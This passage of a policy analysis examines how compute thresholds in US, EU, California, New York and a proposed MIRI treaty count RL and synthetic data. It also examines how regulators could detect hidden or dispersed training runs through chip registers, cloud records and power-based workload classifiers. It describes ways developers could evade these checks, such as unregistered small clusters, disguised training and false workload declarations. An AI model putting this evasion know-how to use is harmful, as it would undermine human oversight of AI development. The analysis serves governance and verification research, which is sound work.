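DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, so an outside company could add up to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL before it became a provider. That is roughly 10 to 40 times what DeepSeek used for R1, so a company that repeated R1's training on the same base would stay far below the limit. Prime Intellect was also far below its own limit, because its RL for INTELLECT-2 added at most about 1% to the computation used to train the base model.

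Cursor probably did cross the one-third threshold. The company attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's computation to its own training, which would be 5.7 times as much as Moonshot AI used for the base model. Even a tenth of that multiple would exceed one-third.

The rule is a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but a poor measure of how much a model has improved. R1 came to rival o1 through post-training that used far less than a third of the FLOP used to train its base model. A fixed fraction also allows more additional training on a larger base model, where the same amount of RL might produce a more dangerous model.

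### California and New York

California's law is more explicit about RL. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly usable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A company must therefore count RL even if it happened later or in another building.

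Counting RL compute could decide whether Grok 4 exceeds the threshold. If xAI split the computation equally between pretraining and RL, and the total was 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within the range of estimates, pretraining alone would fall below the threshold but the total would exceed it.

SB 53 is less clear about synthetic data and rollouts. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and it doesn't specify whether "computing for" RL includes generating rollouts. The natural reading is that it does, since RL requires them, but a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

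It is also unclear whom SB 53 covers when two companies train a model in turn. Its duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL. The model's training totals 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither company has used more than 10²⁶. The second company might still qualify, because the law counts the original training run toward the model's total, but a court could plausibly read the law either way.

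SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new model and must report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state government summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

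New York adopted nearly the same definitions in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's sentence about RL. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

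The amendment also changed which companies face the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the earlier version defined a "large frontier developer" by computation, while the new one uses revenue. A company with little revenue can therefore train a very large model without facing those duties. Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers at all, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That seems to exclude companies like Fireworks AI, which generated Composer 2's rollouts but didn't develop the model.

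### MIRI's proposed treaty

Researchers at MIRI have proposed an international treaty with much lower limits. It would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training at 10²³, and begin monitoring at 10²². It would also require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

The treaty needs a separate limit on post-training because a cap on new pretraining doesn't affect strong base models that already exist. Anyone can download some of these, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5. If developers could spend another 10²⁴ FLOP on RL starting from such a model, the treaty would allow a run many times the size of R1's. If the original training counted towards the cap instead, any further training of V3 would be illegal, even a small adjustment to make it more polite. A separate limit allows small changes while prohibiting large ones.

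Even a limit of 10²³ FLOP is generous by the standards of early 2025. DeepSeek probably used less than that to turn V3 into R1, so the treaty would have allowed the work, though inspectors would have monitored it. The treaty would have prohibited V3's pretraining, which used more than three times the compute allowed for new models.

Distillation needs even less compute. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's 800,000 examples took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the monitoring threshold. If the run takes 1,300 to 2,000 chip-hours, as estimated earlier, 16 H100s could finish it in three to five days, and their owner wouldn't have to register them.

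The registration limit is over 6,000 times lower than the one in the US order. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would draw about 19 kilowatts. At the utilisation assumed earlier for pretraining, it would take about six to thirteen years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one such cluster isn't much use for pretraining. At RL's utilisation, it would reach 10²³ FLOP in one to four years. A developer could reach that total in 100 days with 59 to 234 chips, which would fit in 4 to 15 unregistered clusters.

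INTELLECT-2 suggests that such an arrangement could work for a model of its size. Its trainer may have been a single server with eight H100s, and each volunteer could have stayed below the limit. Whether the treaty would catch a similar run depends on how inspectors define a cluster. If machines that cooperate over the internet count as one cluster, their owners would have to register them together, but an inspector would first have to find out that the machines were cooperating.

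### The documented runs against the rules

The table applies these tests to the runs described in earlier sections, as if every rule had been in force at the time. Totals include the base model, even if another company trained it. "Unknown" means the figure is missing or its plausible range spans the limit.

| Run | Estimated total FLOP | US order: cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | EU: above 10²⁵ FLOP | US order's model test, California and New York: above 10²⁶ | Treaty: above 10²⁴ in total | Treaty: above 10²³ in post-training |
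|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | No figure; at least 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ if built on GPT-4o | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5 | 6 × 10²⁵ to more than 10²⁶ | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | About 5 × 10²⁵ | Unknown | Met | Not met | Met | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵ or more | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Met | Unknown |
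| Grok 4 | 0.9 to 5 × 10²⁶ | Met | Met | Unknown | Met | Met |
| INTELLECT-2 | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Composer 2 | More than 2.8 to 6.1 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| Composer 2.5 | 1.9 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ if Cursor's 85% refers to FLOP | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Met | Met |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. R1's post-training is marked "not met" because the lower end of its estimated range fits the run much better, although the top end just reaches the treaty's limit. GPT-5 is marked "not met" for the 10²⁶ tests based on Epoch AI's central estimate, but it would meet them if its actual compute were a little over twice that estimate. OpenAI has not published a compute figure for GPT-5's post-training, but it very probably exceeded the treaty's limit, because 0.2% of the model's estimated total compute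 would be enough.

Composer 2.5 probably exceeds the EU's threshold too, but its entry is "unknown" because Cursor's 85% figure is ambiguous. The entry for the treaty's post-training limit is more certain, since Cursor's additional training would exceed 10²³ FLOP even if the estimate were 100 times too high.

Only Grok 4 clearly meets the US order's cluster test. Its cluster, Colossus, had 200,000 chips and about twice the required capacity. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 had 2% of the required capacity, and the 512 it used for RL had 0.5%. A test for clusters of 100,000 chips is close to useless for finding every model near R1's level, but much better suited to identifying the few companies that can afford runs like Grok 4.

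The EU's threshold covers more of the leading models but still misses R1. V4-Pro's pretraining alone falls just short of the threshold on the minimum estimate. Adding ten specialist models that each needed as much post-training compute as R1 would bring the total to between 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.05 × 10²⁵. V4-Pro's legal status could therefore depend on RL that DeepSeek ran separately from the final model.

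A post-training limit could fail to catch the same specialists. At R1's size, most or all of them would each stay within the treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP, but together they would use about 3 to 10 times that amount. A developer could train each one at a different site and distil them into a single model afterwards. The limit works only if inspectors add up the specialists' compute, which requires knowing that they all contributed to the same model.

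Every model in the table exceeds the treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ total FLOP, but INTELLECT-2 does so only because of Alibaba's pretraining. Prime Intellect's own training may not even have reached the monitoring threshold.

### Who reports the computation

The EU, California and New York all add up computation across sites, so dispersing a run doesn't take a developer below their thresholds. But it can make it harder for anyone else to notice that the developer has crossed a threshold, and all three rely heavily on the developer for the figures.

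In the EU, the provider estimates its own training computation and notifies the Commission. If it doesn't, the AI Office can ask for documentation, and a panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a model that deserves attention. These checks work better for a model on sale than for a secret one, because experts can test a model on sale and ask why its maker hasn't notified anyone. The Act's definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, so some unreleased models are outside these rules however much computation their training took.

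California doesn't require developers to include a FLOP figure in the report that accompanies a new model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has very different duties from one that uses 1.1 × 10²⁶, but the public sees neither company's calculation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost.

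New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers each developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its chips or training runs. The new state office in charge can adopt further reporting requirements.

Employees can provide information without the company's cooperation. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing staff who handle safety incidents for telling the state's Attorney General that the developer has broken the law. These employees might know that a model's rollouts came from four regions and how much computation they took, even though nobody outside the company could tell. But this requires someone in that role who is willing to speak, and a government running a secret programme could try to prevent that.

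The US order asked companies to report both large computing clusters and models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so officials could compare the two. If a company had declared a cluster of 200,000 chips but no such model, officials would have had good reason to ask how it was using the chips. Both reports came from the companies themselves, but a company hiding a cluster that size would also have to hide it from suppliers, utilities and satellite imagery. A run like R1's would not have required either report.

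MIRI's registration rule would extend that comparison to almost every useful cluster. A register would list DeepSeek's 512 chips, for example, but those chips could have been used for RL, generating synthetic data or serving customers. To enforce the treaty's training limits, inspectors would therefore have to tell these uses apart at thousands of sites, whereas the US order needed only a count of the largest.

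By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

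## What observers can still see when the work is spread out

A regulator checking a developer's figures needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. This evidence could come from satellite images and permits, electricity use, chip sales, cloud companies' records, on-site measurements or people who worked on the training run. Spreading the work over several places affects some of these sources more than others, because it shrinks each site but hardly changes the total amount of hardware.

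### The total footprint of a run

Suppose a developer uses H800 chips to carry out 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in 90 days. Pretraining at a utilisation of 0.25, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume, would need:

10²⁵ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 5,200 chips

RL at 0.125, the middle of their main range, would need twice as many. The table also includes the lower RL range from their appendix. It uses the earlier figure of 1.2 kilowatts per chip and their rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

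| Workload | Utilisation | Chips for 90 days | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.25 | 5,200 | 6 MW | $17 to $34 million |
| RL (main text) | 0.125 | 10,400 | 12 MW | $34 to $67 million |
| RL (appendix) | 0.055 | 23,600 | 28 MW | $77 to $153 million |

If the assumed utilisation is roughly right, RL needs 2 to 4.5 times as much hardware as pretraining for the same counted computation. If the chips in the middle row were split equally among ten sites, each site would need little more than 1 MW, so none would stand out. But someone would still have to buy or rent all 10,400 chips, power them and find people to run them.

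### Most research computation was never in the final run

Even an observer who found every final training run would have missed most of what AI companies do with their research chips. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research computation at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

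| Company | Period of spending | Research computation | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because research jobs often leave chips idle. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind those models.

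Monitoring that looked for one large training run therefore missed most of the activity even before RL became important. The same figures suggest that a frontier developer is easy to notice as a company, because it needs far more chips than its largest run does.

A company that copies frontier models should need fewer experiments, so its total footprint would be closer to that of the training run itself. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

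### Imagery, permits and electricity

Satellite images work best on the largest sites. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because its buildings and power consumption are too large. Such sites also leave records, such as requests to connect to the grid. Epoch AI reports that a request for 200 MW or more takes over 55 months to process, though a developer can shorten the wait by generating its own power, as xAI did at Colossus.

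Splitting pretraining over many sites adds another trace, the fibre between them. Epoch AI's hypothetical network would run underground along major highways, and its builders would need permits in several states. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments could easily track construction on this scale.

RL doesn't need that network, as Cursor showed with Composer 2, and generating synthetic data needs even less. Neither necessarily requires a new building or permit. Images can still help identify who can pretrain a frontier base model or run a very large trainer, because those jobs favour large sites.

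Electricity readings can still help observers find the chips doing the training. In simulations of a meter on a whole site's supply, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 87% of training runs within a day, even under the most effective disguise they tried. In a small experiment, that disguise also raised the computation needed by 93%. Their method relies on detecting the regular power cycle of synchronous training, which chips running inference usually lack. Large batches of inference can have a similar cycle, though, so synthetic data generation might cause false alarms.

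### Chip sales and registers

Sales records cover a developer's chips wherever it installs them. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that governments could track large technology companies' purchases even if the companies spread the chips over many data centres. This argument still largely holds for RL and synthetic data, because both need a great deal of hardware.

Rahman goes further and proposes a register in which owners must report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. He expects the register to work especially well against dispersed training, because dispersal wastes computation and so requires more chips. In his model, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as doing it in one place.

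That reasoning applies to pretraining, the only kind of training he models. RL avoids most of the loss he describes, but a register still helps because low utilisation means that even a run that isn't spread out needs many chips.

A register that covered only data-centre chips would leave out the gaming cards and Macs that developers have already used to generate rollouts for small models.

Two additions would make a register more informative:

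- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded challenge from a server at a known location. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If many registered chips stopped answering at once, the regulator would have a reason to investigate.
- A chip could measure its own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that record clock cycles or other signs of computation. Such a meter would count rollouts and synthetic data as well as pretraining.

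Neither addition would immediately cover the chips already in use. Rahman points out that location checks need firmware that many of these chips lack, and that this gap will last until owners replace them. Even a perfect meter would give only a total for each chip, so the regulator would still have to find out which chips had worked on the same model.

### Cloud providers' records

A cloud company knows who rented its chips, how many they rented and for how long, because it has to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests using this billing data for a rough first classification of customers' work. Providers could also ask customers to declare what they are running and compare the declaration with the records.

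RL doesn't reduce a customer's computing bill. In the 10²⁵ FLOP example, the bill covers about 22 million chip-hours for RL, compared with 11 million for pretraining. If a customer divides the work among several providers, each sees only part of it, so Transformer suggests that providers share information through a government programme.

However, the records are harder to interpret for RL. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the number of chips, steady use near their peak speed, and particular patterns of communication as possible signs of frontier training. An RL run can have fewer chips at each site, and its load rises and falls. Checks based on communication between servers are also weaker for RL than for pretraining.

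*Governing Through the Cloud* cites a classifier that distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy on data from more than 3,000 AI jobs. That result is encouraging, but to identify RL, a provider needs to know what a customer does with a model's output, and two customers with the same architecture may use that output very differently.

The provider may know more than its usage data suggests. Fireworks AI knew that it was generating rollouts for Cursor because that was the service it sold. Synthetic data can leave a similar record with the company whose model produced it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models for distillation. Anthropic could observe this because the requests went through its service.

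A developer that runs an open model on its own chips leaves neither kind of record. For those chips, a regulator would need sales data or access to the site.

### Can measurements tell training from inference?

A verifier with access to a site could measure what the chips are doing. One of the main approaches researchers have tried is to train a classifier on labelled examples of training, inference and other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables, so that a verifier wouldn't have to trust readings that pass through the operator's software.

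In the other approach, the operator declares what work a chip is doing, and the verifier records how the chip behaves during that work and later investigates anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026) tested this with a similar probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The table also includes Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of a whole site's power supply.

| Study | What it measured | Size of the test | Main result | Errors |
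|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% false positives; 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest disguised training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one H200, for five seconds at a time | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | Caught 48% to 88% of the hardest disguised training, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
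| Kimpson | Current in one H200, for 23.4 hours | One model with 168 million parameters | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes it scored | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of a whole site | Simulations only | Caught at least 96% of undisguised runs | 1% false alarms in five-minute readings |

None of these four studies tested RL. Gargiulo and Kulp's training runs were all fine-tuning, and Rahman and Tajdari's examples ranged from image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters.

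The false-positive rates also matter more at the scale of a data centre. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06%, one check of 10,000 chips that were only doing inference would wrongly flag about 300 of them. A verifier could require stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but it might then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested their classifier on disguises that were not in its training data. Over five rounds, they designed 20 types of disguised training and retrained the classifier in response. It averaged 95.2% accuracy on unfamiliar types, or 92.2% when they included attacks designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp cite the average as 98.2%, which is the original study's overall accuracy. Disguised training was easier to detect when it ran on several chips at once, at 99.6% or better.

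The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so an operator using them would need more chips or more time for the same run. That would make the run easier to notice by other means, such as sales records.

### Checking work against a declaration

A verifier can set up Kimpson's detector without examples of forbidden work. He trained it only on recordings of an idle chip, a chip reading prompts and a chip generating text, and it still detected hidden training with a median delay of 3 seconds.

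The low number of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The detector raised no alarms while the chip was generating text, but a test this short can't statistically rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. The paper also used only one small model, whereas a commercial site might serve many models to customers with very different requests.

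The recordings of declared work are the weak point. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of them, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But other errors in the recordings made it miss all 188 episodes while raising no alarms during declared work. He recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, repeat them over several sessions and regularly test the detector with known training. Some of those tests should use training that closely resembles the declared work, because a detector that recognises ordinary training may miss training that looks more like inference.

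An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### What RL would change on site

Whether a verifier can recognise RL probably depends on which chips they measure. The trainer's activity should resemble the training in these studies. But Gargiulo and Kulp found the weight update to be the most recognisable part, and each of their training recordings contained at least one. INTELLECT-2's trainer made eight updates in about 21 minutes, so most five-second recordings would contain none. The verifier might still recognise the work from the backward pass, and would eventually capture an update by recording for longer.

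Some systems use the same chips for both training and inference, as DeepSeek did for R1. Kimpson's results are encouraging here, because his hidden episodes also alternated with inference on one chip. We don't yet know whether the method works on a large model spread over many chips.

Chips that only generate rollouts are harder to identify as part of a training run, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because their work is inference. A detector that compares their activity with a declaration of text generation should also find nothing unusual, since they are generating text. If inspectors count only the chips labelled as training, they leave out the rollouts, which made up most of INTELLECT-2's reported computation.

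Rahman and Tajdari argue that training has an unavoidable physical constraint, since it takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. This difference may help inspectors find the trainer, but it doesn't help at sites that only generate outputs.

A verifier could learn more by re-running samples of the declared work, perhaps with a tool like TOPLOC, which can check whether a given model produced a text. If a site claimed to serve one released model but was generating rollouts, its model would change slightly every few minutes. Re-running its answers with the declared weights might expose the difference, at least once enough training steps had accumulated. Successive versions differ very little, so this would need testing, which none of the four studies did. Kimpson notes that power readings put a much tighter limit on hidden computation once a verifier can re-run the declared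 work.

Generating synthetic data would pass even that test, because the site can run exactly the model and prompts it declared, and someone may train on the answers a year later. To count this computation as training, a regulator needs records of what happened to the output.

### The case for combining registers with declarations

Because each method has gaps, the main proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification, including monitoring built into chips, whistleblower programmes and conventional intelligence work. Rahman says their approach to chips combines ownership records with hardware that can report on itself. Kimpson adds that Baker and colleagues would record examples of permitted work on the verifier's own chips. This would keep the operator away from the recordings, but the examples would have to match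 how the operator's chips behave.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulates pretraining on many clusters, each small enough to avoid registration under MIRI's proposed treaty. He finds that a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion. He concludes that current technical countermeasures are insufficient, but that combining a register with whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence work would make it possible to monitor such runs again.

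The simulation supports the first conclusion better at the lower levels than at the highest. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in one place with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He bases most of his efficiency assumptions on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and extrapolates from them by a factor of 10 to 300.

Rahman rates each measure by how well it would work against private groups and against states. The last column is an inference from the runs and studies described above, not part of his assessment.

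| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Effect of RL and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Still counts the chips it covers, but not their purpose |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Staff at a generating site may not know how others use its output |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Still relevant, because a generating site needs room for a complete model |
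| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Inspectors also have to trace outputs and model versions |

The memory rule would require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow. Rahman estimates that it would make a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP about 50% more expensive and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites mean more purchases to trace and more people who might reveal the run. He expects the rule not to affect ordinary research workstations and most small servers.

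Insiders are a stronger safeguard when a dispersed run needs many people to install and maintain equipment. Rahman suggests a programme like the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. RL weakens this safeguard somewhat if the developer rents hardware for generating samples that other companies already operate, but the developer's own researchers still know what they are training. A state can do much more than a company to keep its staff silent.

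Declarations would give inspectors and insiders something specific to contradict. Without them, a verifier has to decide whether an unfamiliar pattern is forbidden training or one of many legitimate jobs. Kimpson argues that an agreement could avoid this by requiring operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload would count as an anomaly. For RL, operators would have to declare what they are using inference for, not just that they are running it. An operator that declared customer service while generating rollouts would be making a false statement, which a colleague, a customer list or a stored file could disprove.

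Inspectors could look for that evidence during short-notice inspections. The United States and Russia carried out 18 such inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022, according to Rahman, who thinks inspecting even one site could expose the rest of a dispersed run. That seems plausible for RL, because a generating site has to hold a copy of the model and receive new versions from somewhere. A site that produced synthetic data months earlier may have only an ordinary model left and, if its operator kept them, records of where the text went.
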